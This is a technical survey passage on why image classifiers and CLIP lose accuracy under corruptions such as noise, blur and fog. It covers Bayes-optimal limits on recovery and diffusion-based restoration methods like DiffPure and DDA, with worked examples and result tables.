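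Phones, cars and robots often run compressed models on imperfect pictures. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 7-billion-parameter model, stored at four bits per weight to save memory, with a 500-million-parameter model. Erol blurred 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly, at roughly severity 2, and each model then got three wrong. In a further comparison, the four-bit storage accounted for 3 points of extra loss under blur. With 100 pictures, that is three answers, far too few to show whether compression makes a model more sensitive to blur. The blur was also mild, so the test doesn't show how the two models compare under heavier damage.

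### Fine detail and texture

Networks may depend too much on fine detail. An image's low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and its high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Texture, such as fur, is largely high-frequency. Noise hides this detail and blur removes it, so a network that recognises a cat by its fur would fail on noisy or blurred images, while a person could still recognise the cat by its outline.

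This account dates back to at least 2018. Yang and colleagues credit Geirhos and colleagues with showing that year that a bias towards texture over shape plays a key role in performance on corrupted inputs, and Yin and colleagues with separating the effects of low and high frequencies in 2019. They also cite a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper, in which several explanations based on such biases did not hold up.

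ResNet-50's results only partly fit this account. As expected, its accuracy is low under noise and blur, averaging 6.5% and 13.0%. But JPEG compression also discards mostly fine detail, and ResNet-50 still gets 43.2% right. Low contrast is the clearest exception. It is the most damaging corruption of all, even though it shrinks coarse and fine differences by the same factor and so hardly changes the balance between shape and texture. Fog and frost also seem not to fit, since they add large, smooth patterns rather than fine ones. Reliance on detail is a plausible cause of the losses under noise and blur, but the loss under low contrast must have another cause.

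### Shifted values inside the network

Part of the answer may lie in the values that pass between layers. ResNet-50 and many similar networks rescale these values by a step called batch normalization:

â = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is the output of one feature detector, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that output on the training images. For clean images, â therefore has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and the later layers learn to work with values in this range. After training, μ and σ stay fixed. If low contrast reduces the standard deviation of a to a fifth without changing its mean, the standard deviation of â falls to about 0.2, and the later layers receive much smaller values for strong responses than they did in training. A change in the mean does similar harm, because the detector may then seem to be active everywhere or nowhere.

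This would explain why contrast is so damaging, and it is the reasoning behind remedies that recompute μ and σ from the corrupted images. But it cannot be a general explanation, because Swin and ConvNeXt use normalization that computes the mean and spread afresh for each input, and they still lose about half of their accuracy.

Yang and colleagues looked at the internal values more directly, in ResNet-18. For each feature they compared the change in its output z with the change in the input:

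sensitivity = ‖ z(x) − z(x̃) ‖ / ‖ x − x̃ ‖

Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of features with low sensitivity shrank from the early layers to the deep ones, so minor damage in the early layers seems to grow as it passes through the network.

They then tested whether sensitive features cause errors. They ranked the detectors in the network's first stage by sensitivity, switched off either the sensitive half or the stable half, and retrained a final linear layer on clean images. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when it kept the stable half. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since they intervened on the network. But they measured the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy, which, like relative mCE, can favour a network that is poor on clean images. The experiment also covers any kind of change in the features, so it does not isolate the effect of shifts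 in their mean and spread.

### Shrinking embeddings

CLIP shows a different symptom. As corruption gets stronger, its embeddings of different pictures become more alike. *Mint* (2025) calls this variance collapse. If z̄_k is the average embedding of the images in class k, z̄ the average over all images, and C the number of classes, then the variance between classes is

V = (1/C) · Σ_k ‖ z̄_k − z̄ ‖²

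*Mint* compares V with CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C in 76 settings, covering the clean images and every corruption at every severity, and finds a correlation of 0.98. The variance within each class also shrinks, so images of the same class move closer together as the classes move closer to each other.

Shrinking the arrangement of image embeddings keeps the classes apart, but it may still cause errors because CLIP's text embeddings stay where they are. An image's embedding can be written as z̄ + d, where z̄ is the average image embedding and d is this image's difference from it. The score for a class with text embedding t is then t·z̄ + t·d. For a given class, the first term is the same for every picture, and only the second depends on what the picture contains. If the first term favours "cat" over "dog" by 0.01 and, for a particular photograph of a dog, the second favours "dog" by 0.03,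 CLIP answers "dog" by a margin of 0.02. If corruption shrinks d to a quarter of its length, the second term favours "dog" by only 0.0075, and CLIP answers "cat". With enough shrinking, CLIP gives nearly every picture the same few labels.

The correlation of 0.98 does not prove that this happens. Stronger corruption lowers both accuracy and variance, so the two would move together even if neither caused the other. Shrinking could also mean that the encoder has failed to extract the relevant information, in which case stretching the embeddings would not recover it. *Uniformity First* (2025) takes this view of CLIP's weakness, and uses how evenly embeddings spread over a sphere to estimate how much information about the input they preserve.

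Some encoders react less strongly to corruption than CLIP. *Align & Invert* (2025) compares DINOv2's features for 100 clean ImageNet pictures with those for blurred or low-resolution copies, and finds that they stay very similar even when the damage is easy to see. This agrees with DINOv2's good score on ImageNet-C. However, the comparison leaves out noise and weather, and high similarity is only informative if the features of unrelated pictures are much less similar.

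These accounts are compatible, and one may lead to another: a corruption disturbs fine detail, the disturbance grows through the layers, and the final embeddings carry less information about the object. *BATCLIP* suggests a simpler, underlying explanation, that CLIP does poorly because its training never prepared the image encoder for such corruptions. The gain that ResNet-50 makes from a modern training recipe, with no change in its design, also suggests that training matters.

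### Comparison with human vision

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on distorted pictures, and people did better on most of the distortions. Networks trained on a distortion could match or even outperform people on that distortion. But a network trained on one kind of noise still failed on another that looked almost the same to people. This was strong evidence that the networks had learned to handle the particular noise rather than noise in general.

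Later work has weakened this conclusion but not overturned it. Training on varied alterations now gives some protection against unfamiliar corruptions, as AugMix's results on ImageNet-C̄ showed, and large pretrained models are much more robust to begin with. Zimmerli and colleagues compared networks with people again in 2025, using coloured geometric patterns laid over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each of four pattern strengths, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength. At the strongest level, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people labelled correctly. DINOv2 came close to the human results, as did a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of pattern. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even at the weakest level.

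Zimmerli and colleagues found a milder form of the old failure. ResNet-50s trained on these patterns could handle new shapes, sizes and rotations, but the training did not help with new colours. The networks had learned something more general than one fixed pattern, but much less than a person knows about looking past an obstruction.

Six people and 25 pictures per level are enough to detect a large gap but not to measure it precisely. The task was also much easier than ImageNet's. A rough outline can be enough to choose between ten very different classes, but some of ImageNet's classes differ only in details that a severe corruption may have destroyed. Human success on these pictures therefore does not prove that an ImageNet-C image at severity 5 still contains enough information to identify the right label.

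## How much of the loss can be recovered in principle

Corruption lowers accuracy in two ways. It destroys some of the information about the label, which no later processing can restore. It also changes the input in ways that a classifier trained on clean data handles badly, and this part of the loss is recoverable. If the distribution of clean inputs and the corruption are both known, Bayes' rule determines the size of each part.

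### The best prediction for a corrupted input

The most accurate classifier for corrupted inputs, called the Bayes classifier, picks the label y with the highest probability p(y | x̃). To find this probability, one considers every clean input x that could have produced x̃:

p(y | x̃) = ∫ p(y | x, x̃) · p(x | x̃) dx

This is true for any corruption. The next step assumes that, given the clean input, the corrupted one carries no further information about the label. Then p(y | x, x̃) equals p(y | x), and

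p(y | x̃) = ∫ p(y | x) · p(x | x̃) dx

A good classifier trained on clean inputs already estimates p(y | x). The other factor, p(x | x̃), is the distribution of possible clean versions of the input. Ahmad and Tresp derived this formula for neural networks in the early 1990s in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, and treated a missing feature as one with unlimited noise.

The assumption holds in ImageNet-C, because the same corruption algorithms run on every image, whatever its label. It can fail elsewhere, for example if a hospital uses a noisy portable scanner mainly for its sickest patients. The noise is then evidence of illness, so removing it can discard information that a clean scan would not contain. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) warns that a link between missing data and the outcome can significantly affect the results.

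Bayes' rule splits p(x | x̃) into two parts:

p(x | x̃) = κ(x̃ | x) · p(x) / ∫ κ(x̃ | x′) · p(x′) dx′

The corruption model κ(x̃ | x), which many papers write as p(x̃ | x), must give the probability of the observed input x̃ for each candidate clean image x. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, this probability is proportional to exp(−‖x̃ − x‖² / 2τ²). For a black rectangle at a known position, it is zero for every candidate that differs from x̃ at any visible pixel, and equal for all other candidates. The generative model p(x) must give the candidates' relative probabilities for the kind of images the classifier will receive in use.

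For Gaussian noise, a diffusion model covers both parts. Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, explain this with Tweedie's formula. If x_σ is a clean image plus noise of standard deviation σ, and p_σ is the distribution of such noisy images, then

average of x given x_σ = x_σ + σ² · ∇ log p_σ(x_σ)

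For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average clean image given a noisy image x̃ is E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃), where the gradient points towards more probable noisy images. A denoiser learns to predict this average directly, so it never has to compute p(x). Fog and blur need a separate corruption model. Exact sampling from p(x | x̃) is intractable when a denoiser represents p(x) only implicitly, as *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) points out, so practical methods draw approximate samples.

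Even a perfect generative model of clean images cannot determine p(x | x̃) without a model of the corruption. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) note in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that without one, we also know nothing useful about the distribution of corrupted inputs, so we cannot look for the best classifier for them. Practical methods instead make a general assumption about the unknown corruption. Diffusion purification, for example, relies on added Gaussian noise to mask it.

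### An example with two features

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two features. Feature 1 is the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and feature 2 is the label plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A linear classifier adds the features with weights w₁ and w₂ and answers +1 if the sum is positive. If the noise variances are v₁ and v₂, then

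accuracy = Φ( (w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best weights are 1/v₁ and 1/v₂. Here the variances are 0.25 and 1, so the best clean classifier weights the features 4 to 1, and its accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = 98.7%.

Corruption adds noise of standard deviation 2 to feature 1, raising its variance to 4.25. The clean classifier still gives most of the weight to this feature, and its accuracy falls to Φ(5/√69) = 72.6%. The best classifier for the corrupted inputs reduces the weight on feature 1 from 4 to 1/4.25, or about 0.24, and is 86.7% accurate. About 14 of the 26 percentage points lost can be recovered, and the other 12 cannot.

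The clean classifier is less accurate than feature 2 alone, which gives 84.1%. Most of the recoverable loss comes from depending on a feature that has become unreliable.

A correction based on the wrong corruption model can recover less, or even do harm. The accuracies below are for the same corrupted inputs:

| Assumed corruption | Weights on features 1 and 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean classifier) | 4 and 1 | 72.6% |
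| Noise of 1 on feature 1 | 0.8 and 1 | 82.5% |
| Noise of 2 on feature 1 (correct) | 0.24 and 1 | 86.7% |
| Noise of 4 on feature 1 | 0.06 and 1 | 85.4% |
| Noise of 2 on feature 2 | 4 and 0.2 | 69.5% |

In this example, misestimating the strength of the noise by a factor of two lowers accuracy by at most about 4 points. Correcting for noise on the wrong feature gives lower accuracy than making no correction.

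In other cases nothing is recoverable. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyse two equally likely Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same noise variance σ² in every direction. The best classifier picks the nearer mean, and its error is

error = 1 − Φ( ‖μ‖ / σ )

Adding noise of variance τ² equally to every feature increases the noise variance from σ² to σ² + τ². The classes overlap more, but the nearer mean is still the best choice, so the clean classifier is already optimal and none of the lost accuracy can be recovered. For example, with two features, class means of +1 and −1 in each, and noise of standard deviation 0.5, accuracy is 99.8%. Adding noise of standard deviation 2 to both features lowers it to 75.4%.

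Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is also equally strong at every pixel, but its damage may not be permanent, because photographs are very different from these two classes. Noise hides fine texture, so a classifier that relies on texture could gain accuracy by giving more weight to shape.

Nobody knows p(x) exactly for photographs, so nobody can calculate the limit for ImageNet-C. The best measured accuracy is a lower bound on that limit. At severity 5, ConvNeXt-B scores 27 points more than ResNet-50, so at least 27 of the 58 points that ResNet-50 loses are recoverable in principle, and the true share may be much larger.

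### Why restoration cannot beat the limit

Let r be any restoration method and g any classifier. Applying g to the restored input r(x̃) is itself a way of classifying x̃, so it cannot be more accurate than the Bayes classifier for x̃, which is the most accurate possible. This holds even if r uses random numbers, because they contain no information about the label. The limit follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

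A generative model cannot exceed the limit, even though it adds a great deal of knowledge about images. The Bayes classifier for corrupted inputs already uses the exact distribution of clean images, which a trained generative model can at best approximate well. For example, if the model adds plausible whiskers to a blurred image of a cat, the whiskers are not new evidence that the animal is a cat.

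Liu and colleagues also found that, with two classes, corruption leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged if and only if no corrupted input could have come both from a clean input that favours one class and from a clean input that favours the other. For example, blur that hides a dog's breed is harmless if the classes are "dog" and "ship". Gaussian noise never quite meets this condition, because it could in theory turn any image into any other, but the resulting loss can be negligible.

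Restoration can still help a fixed classifier. A classifier trained on clean data is usually far from optimal on corrupted inputs, and Turgeman and Tirer consider it obvious that bringing the inputs closer to the training data should help. In the two-feature example, a good restoration step could raise the unchanged classifier's accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, which is the upper limit.

### Reaching the limit by training

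A network can also reach this limit without a generative model if it is trained to predict the labels of clean training images after the right corruption has been applied to them. With enough examples and a flexible enough network, the outputs approach p(y | x̃). Tresp, Ahmad and Neuneier showed in *Training Neural Networks with Deficient Data* that a network trained on noisy inputs converges to the clean function averaged over the possible clean inputs, which is the same integral as before. The training images act as samples from p(x) and the corruption program generates samples from κ(x̃ | x), so the network learns the average without representing either distribution separately.

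Liu and colleagues therefore recommend training directly on simulated corrupted inputs when the corruption is known, and consider restoration useless for accuracy in that case. When the corruption is unknown, they recommend keeping the classifier fixed and choosing a restoration method by both the classifier's error on the restored images and how closely those images match the clean ones.

Their first recommendation is right for unlimited data, but real training sets are finite. Turgeman and Tirer studied a classifier that estimates the two class means from N labelled examples each. With d features and separation S = ‖μ‖²/σ², its error is approximately

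error ≈ 1 − Φ( √S / √( 1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²) ) )

The extra terms under the lower root come from errors in the estimated means, and they grow with d. A processing step that removes uninformative directions but keeps the classes as far apart as before reduces d and leaves S unchanged. With S = 2.25 and N = 1,000, reducing 2,000 features to 1,000 lowers the error from 10.6% to 8.8%. The Bayes classifier's error is 6.7% with or without this step. One can learn the step from unlabelled data, which are often much easier to get than labelled data.

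They then tested denoising on CIFAR-10, with equally strong Gaussian noise in the training and test images. Their denoiser had learned from 15,000 clean, unlabelled images outside the classifier's training set. A new classifier trained on the denoised images made fewer errors than one trained on the noisy images. The relative benefit rose and then fell as the number of labelled images increased, as their theory predicts. Part of the gain may come from the extra images rather than from denoising itself. However, a denoiser trained without clean reference images gave similar results, so access to clean images cannot be the whole explanation.

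Retraining also makes the quality of the restoration less important. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) proves that, with unlimited data, a flexible predictor trained on filled-in inputs is optimal for almost any method of filling them in, because it adapts to the values the method produces. A fixed classifier trained on clean data cannot adapt this way, so it depends much more on realistic restorations.

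Direct training is harder when the corruption varies from one input to the next. If any of d features can be missing, there are 2^d patterns of missing features, or 1,024 for ten features. Tresp and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to learn one model of the clean data and relate every damaged input to it. Modern networks can generalize between similar corruptions, so they do not need separate training data for every combination, but the training data must still include examples that resemble the corruptions expected in use. A generative model could be reused for a new corruption by changing only κ.

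### Average images, single samples and averaged predictions

There are several ways to pass p(x | x̃) on to a clean classifier. One can average all the possible clean images and classify the result, or draw one possible clean image and classify that. One can also draw K images x₁, …, x_K, classify each of them, and average the predicted probabilities:

p(y | x̃) ≈ (1/K) · Σ_k p(y | x_k)

Averaging the predictions approximates the Bayes formula directly, and the approximation improves as K grows. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* proves that averaging gives the best prediction for incomplete data if the clean predictor and the conditional distribution are correct and the pattern of missing values depends only on features that are always observed.

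In the two-feature example, averaging the predictions gives the full 86.7%. Classifying a single sample gives only about 81%, because the choice of sample adds a random error. Classifying the average input also gives 86.7%, but the classifier becomes far too confident, because a single restored value doesn't reflect how uncertain feature 1 is. For example, when the corrupted feature 1 is −1.5 and feature 2 is 1, the average clean value of feature 1 is 0.45. The clean classifier then gives +1 a probability of 99.6%, but the correct probability is 78%.

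The average image can also give the wrong label. Suppose a camera fault swaps the red and blue channels in a random half of all pictures. Birds of species A are red or blue, equally often, and birds of species B are purple. If a picture from this camera shows a red bird, the actual bird was red or blue, so it must be species A. But the average of a red bird and a blue bird is purple, so the clean classifier labels it B. The classifier would give the right label for any single sample, and also for the unrestored picture.

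The purple bird nevertheless has the smaller pixel error. If blue is −1, purple is 0 and red is +1, the squared error of the average is always 1, while that of a single sample is equally likely to be 0 or 4, for a mean of 2. Averaging also reduces pixel error in real restoration methods. In *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* (2026), the average of 64 deblurred versions of a face scored 32.49 decibels on PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, against 30.61 for the individual versions. *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling* (2026) reports that averaging samples can produce an intermediate colour, which improves PSNR but no longer reflects the variety of plausible colours. The restoration method with the best PSNR is therefore not necessarily the best for a classifier.

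Classifying the average of the possible clean inputs works well when the classifier's output is nearly linear over their range, because the output for the average input is then close to the average output. Near-linearity is plausible when the possible images differ only slightly, as they do under mild noise, but less so when they differ in colour, shape or object.

Ahmad and Tresp compared such approaches on networks that recognised seven hand gestures from ten numbers describing fingertip positions. They deleted some of the numbers at random. The best network averaged its predictions over the possible values of the missing numbers, weighted by their probability. With half of the numbers missing, it still ranked the right gesture first or second about 90% of the time. Filling in the mean did worse, as did averaging over all values with equal weight. This supports using both parts of the formula,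 although first or second place among seven is an easy standard and the gestures came from a computer model of a hand. On complete inputs, the same network was the least accurate of the three, at 91.4% against 92% and 93.3%.

Averaging predictions takes a lot of computation with a diffusion model. At 1,000 denoising steps per image, 64 samples take 64,000 runs of the network for each input. The standard error of a probability averaged over K samples is at most 0.5/√K, or about 0.06 for 64 samples, so a few samples may be enough when one class is clearly ahead.

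### Errors from the generative model

The less information a corrupted input contains, the more the prediction depends on the generative model. For two candidate clean images a and b, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | x̃) / p(b | x̃) = [ κ(x̃ | a) / κ(x̃ | b) ] · [ p(a) / p(b) ]

If the corruption has removed every difference between a and b, the first ratio is 1, and the generative model alone decides between them.

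Suppose blur hides the ears of a terrier. Norwich terriers have upright ears and Norfolk terriers have folded ones. If 95% of such dogs in the generative model's training data were Norwich terriers, about 95% of the restored pictures will have sharp, upright ears. A classifier that assigns 99% probability to the correct breed when the ears are visible will then usually assign 99% to Norwich, even though the generative model made up the ears. If the two breeds are equally common where the camera is used, the correct probability is 50%.

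Averaging predictions corrects the false certainty that comes from choosing a single restoration, but not the error in p(x). It would give "Norwich" a probability of about 94%, because the pictures it averages over come from the same biased model.

In the two-feature example, corruption magnifies the effect of such a bias. Suppose a Bayes classifier uses a false prior in which the label +1 is nine times as common as −1. On clean inputs, its accuracy falls only from 98.7% to 97.8%, because the features nearly always outweigh the prior. On corrupted inputs, it falls from 86.7% to 76.6%, and the classifier mislabels 45% of the inputs with label −1. Good results on clean or mildly corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that a generative model is safe to use on badly corrupted ones.

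The bias can involve shapes, colours or backgrounds as well as how common each class is, since the model may have learned typical features that do not fit a particular object. *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes false matches in face recognition to this mechanism. Rare objects are especially at risk because the model will tend to replace their unusual details with common ones.

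A wrong p(x) is hard to notice in use because there are no clean images to compare with. Shoushtari and colleagues estimate the mismatch from corrupted images alone. They take two diffusion models, one trained on the right kind of image and one on another kind, and add up the differences between their denoising results over all noise levels. They tested this on photographs of faces with erased patches. The wrong models were trained on faces in artworks, animal faces and microscope images. The estimates closely followed those from complete photographs, and the model trained on artworks had the smallest mismatch. Adjusting the wrong models on corrupted images alone reduced the mismatch and improved the reconstructions. But the comparison requires a known corruption and a diffusion model of the right kind of image, and better reconstructions do not guarantee better classification.

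## Restoring an input when the corruption is unknown

Without a corruption model κ(x̃ | x), restoration has to rely on a general assumption about how corrupted images differ from clean ones. The first methods were designed to remove adversarial perturbations, so they relied on the difference being small.

### Early defences against adversarial perturbations

*PixelDefend* (2017) uses an autoregressive model called PixelCNN. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, the idea is that adversarial images lie where the distribution of clean images has low probability. PixelDefend therefore looks for the most probable image close to the input:

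x̂ = the x with the highest p(x) such that no pixel value differs from x̃ by more than ε

An exact search would take far too long, so the method picks pixel values greedily. It reached 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but a later attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced this to 9%. The method is also poorly suited to strong corruption. Fog can change pixel values by far more than a small ε, so the most probable image within ε of a foggy photograph is still foggy.

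Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) uses the generator G of a generative adversarial network to find the noise vector z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, and passes G(z) to the classifier. This discards whatever G cannot reproduce, which may include details of a clean photograph as well as the perturbation.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) compared several generative models for restoring the inputs to a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. With a variational autoencoder, the classifier's accuracy was 99.4% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. With a generative adversarial network and a fast encoder in place of the search, accuracy was 94.0% on clean images and 75.0% on attacked ones. Apparently the autoencoder reproduced its inputs so faithfully that it reproduced the perturbations as well. Other restoration methods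 face the same conflict between keeping the object and removing the damage.

### Diffusion purification and the noise level

Nie and colleagues' method, DiffPure, adds Gaussian noise to the input by running a diffusion model's forward process up to step t*. It then runs the reverse process back to step 0 and classifies the result. The added noise should hide the perturbation, and the reverse process should produce a clean image that fits what is still visible. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining.

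Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and perturbed images steadily more alike, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof doesn't depend on the cause of the perturbation, so it also covers fog and blur. But noise also makes images of different classes, such as cats and dogs, more alike. A second theorem bounds the distance between the restored and the clean image by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is most useful for small perturbations, such as the paper's ImageNet attacks, which changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

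A single pixel is enough to show the cost of too much noise. Suppose its clean value is −1 or +1, equally often. A deterministic reverse process returns the value nearer to the noisy one, so it makes a mistake whenever the noise pushes the pixel across zero:

P(wrong value) = Φ( −√( ᾱ / (1−ᾱ) ) )

The process returns the wrong value in 2.3% of cases at ᾱ = 0.8 (about step 145 of the usual 1,000) and in 15.9% at ᾱ = 0.5 (about step 259). A random reverse process draws from all the clean values that fit the noisy one, and is wrong more often, in 3.4% of cases at ᾱ = 0.8 and 22.5% at ᾱ = 0.5.

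Large features survive more noise than small ones, so a cat's whiskers disappear at a lower noise level than its outline. If four neighbouring pixels always share the same value, their noise partly averages out, and the deterministic error at ᾱ = 0.5 is only 2.3%.

The best noise level depends on both the damage and the task. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues got the best accuracy on attacked images with t* between 75 and 150, depending on the type of attack. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, for example from 91.0% at step 75 to 89.0% at step 100. For the eyeglasses classifier they could use a t* as high as 500, probably because glasses are a large feature and there are only two possible answers. On ImageNet they used step 150, and DiffPure lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by about 9 points, to 67.8%, which is a large loss if most inputs are clean.

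The randomness of the reverse process also lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a deterministic version had a clean accuracy of 90.8%, against 89.0% for the random one, but did far worse against attackers who knew the defence. Ordinary corruption, such as fog, does not adapt to a defence, so the deterministic version might be the better choice there, though Nie and colleagues did not test this. They warn that DiffPure is slow and cannot handle corruptions of colour.

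### Diffusion-Driven Adaptation step by step

Gao and colleagues designed Diffusion-Driven Adaptation, or DDA, for corruptions rather than attacks. They train the diffusion model on clean images and leave the classifier unchanged. DDA treats each image separately, so unlike many methods that update the classifier, it does not depend on which other images arrive. For a corrupted input x̃, the procedure is:

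1. Add Gaussian noise to x̃ up to a chosen step N.
2. Take one reverse step with the diffusion model, which gives a proposal for x_{t−1}.
3. Calculate x̂_0, the model's current estimate of the clean image.
4. Shift the proposal so that a blurred copy of x̂_0 comes closer to a blurred copy of x̃.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. Classify both x̃ and the restored image, and average the two predictions.

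Step 4 is the guide. Its formula is

x_{t−1} ← x_{t−1} − w · ∇ ‖ φ(x̃) − φ(x̂_0) ‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_t, and w sets the strength of the guide. The low-pass filter φ shrinks an image by a factor D and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail. Gao and colleagues use D = 4 and w = 6. They compare x̃ with x̂_0 instead of x_t because x_t still contains the added noise, and matching it directly would interfere with the denoising.

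The noise hides fine damage, and the guide prevents the reverse process from turning the object into something else. To test this, Gao and colleagues removed one part at a time and classified only the restored image. In each cell below, the first figure is for ResNet-50 and the second for ConvNeXt-T:

| Parts used | Shot noise | Elastic transformation | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising and denoising, no guide | 19.5%, 21.0% | 24.5%, 25.8% | 13.9%, 15.0% |
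| Guide, but starting from pure noise | 20.7%, 26.9% | 17.7%, 24.8% | 7.6%, 13.4% |
| Both | 48.7%, 57.3% | 32.3%, 41.2% | 12.0%, 19.9% |

Without the guide, the two classifiers differ by less than 2 points, compared with about 8 or 9 points with both parts. ConvNeXt-T is normally much better on corrupted images, so the images restored without the guide had probably lost details that it could have used. Starting from the noised input also helps, because it gives the reverse process more information than the blurred copy alone.

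Glass blur is an exception for ResNet-50, which was more accurate without the guide (13.9%) than with it (12.0%). The blurred copy of a blurred photograph contains much of the original blur, so matching the copy brings that blur back.

As expected, a weaker guide helps with blur. Reducing w from 6 to 3 raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 12.0% to 17.9% on glass blur and from 32.3% to 38.0% on elastic transformation. On shot noise, ResNet-50 lost only half a point, but ConvNeXt-T lost 3.2. A coarser filter, D = 8, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on glass blur to 19.7% but lowered it on shot noise to 40.4%. No single setting is best for all three corruptions, so someone who does not know the corruption cannot tell which setting to use.

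The averaging in step 6 limits the harm from a bad restoration. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 55% and "spider web" 10% for the original image, but "dog" 15% and "spider web" 40% for the restored one. The averages are 35% and 25%, so the answer is still "dog". Averaging can also produce a wrong answer when the classifier is very confident in a wrong label for one image and only slightly favors the right label for the other.

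Gao and colleagues also tried alternatives to averaging the predictions for the two images. Choosing the more confident prediction was almost as accurate (49.2% against 49.4% with ConvNeXt-B). Blending the images before classification was less accurate, especially with ResNet-50 (23.8% against 29.7%). A blended image still contains some of the damage and may resemble neither a clean photograph nor a restored one.

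### Accuracy with DiffPure and DDA

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Gao and colleagues ran DiffPure and DDA with the same diffusion model.

| Network | No restoration | DiffPure | DDA, restored image only | DDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
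| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 28.8% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 32.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

DiffPure lowers the accuracy of all five networks, while DDA raises it, by 11.0 points for ResNet-50 but only 3.8 for ConvNeXt-B. For the two largest networks, the restored image alone gives lower accuracy than the corrupted one, so the improvement depends entirely on averaging the predictions for the two images. The networks seem to make different mistakes on the two images, which is why averaging can give higher accuracy than either image alone.

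Averaging does not explain why DDA beats DiffPure. Gao and colleagues also added the averaging step to DiffPure, and DDA without averaging still did better. However, they ran DiffPure at step 150, the setting used against adversarial attacks on ImageNet, and a different noise level might suit corruptions better.

DDA restores only a small part of the accuracy these networks lose. ResNet-50 recovers 19% of its 58-point loss, and ConvNeXt-B recovers 10% of its 38-point loss. DDA still helps stronger networks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet from 51.7% to 55.4%.

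The results are weaker on the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C̄. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4%, but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T's from 47.2% to 46.3%. DiffPure lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. On another test set, in which every photograph has a watermark, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%. DDA can therefore remove some damage that looks nothing like Gaussian noise, but it does not reliably improve a modern classifier's accuracy under an unfamiliar corruption.

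### Why DDA removes noise but not fog

Yu and colleagues give the results for each corruption, using ResNet-50 and 500 photographs at severity 5:

| Corruption | No restoration | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% |
| Impulse noise | 6.0% | 4.4% | 49.6% |
| Shot noise | 8.2% | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 24.6% | 47.8% |
| Elastic transformation | 14.6% | 18.6% | 34.2% |
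| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 43.2% | 50.2% |
| Glass blur | 5.8% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Motion blur | 12.8% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Zoom blur | 21.2% | 9.8% | 23.4% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Snow | 16.8% | 10.0% | 19.4% |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 42.6% | 55.0% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| Contrast | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% |

About 70% of DDA's total gain comes from the three kinds of noise. Average accuracy over the other 12 corruptions rises only from 21.4% to 26.2%. The 2.8-point drop for fog amounts to 14 photographs and could be due to chance, but DDA clearly brings no meaningful improvement there.

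DDA works well on noise because the filter removes most of it from the guide. If the filter averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, independent noise with a standard deviation of 60 brightness levels falls to 15 levels. The guide is then a fairly clean outline of the scene, and the diffusion model fills in the detail. Fog that brightens a whole region by 60 levels passes through the filter unchanged, so the guide steers the reverse process to put the fog back.

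*Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared DDA's restored images with the corrupted and clean versions using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. The restored images were 0.421 from the corrupted image and 0.608 from the clean one, so they looked more like the damaged input than like the photograph they were meant to recover, as one would expect if the guide preserves much of the damage.

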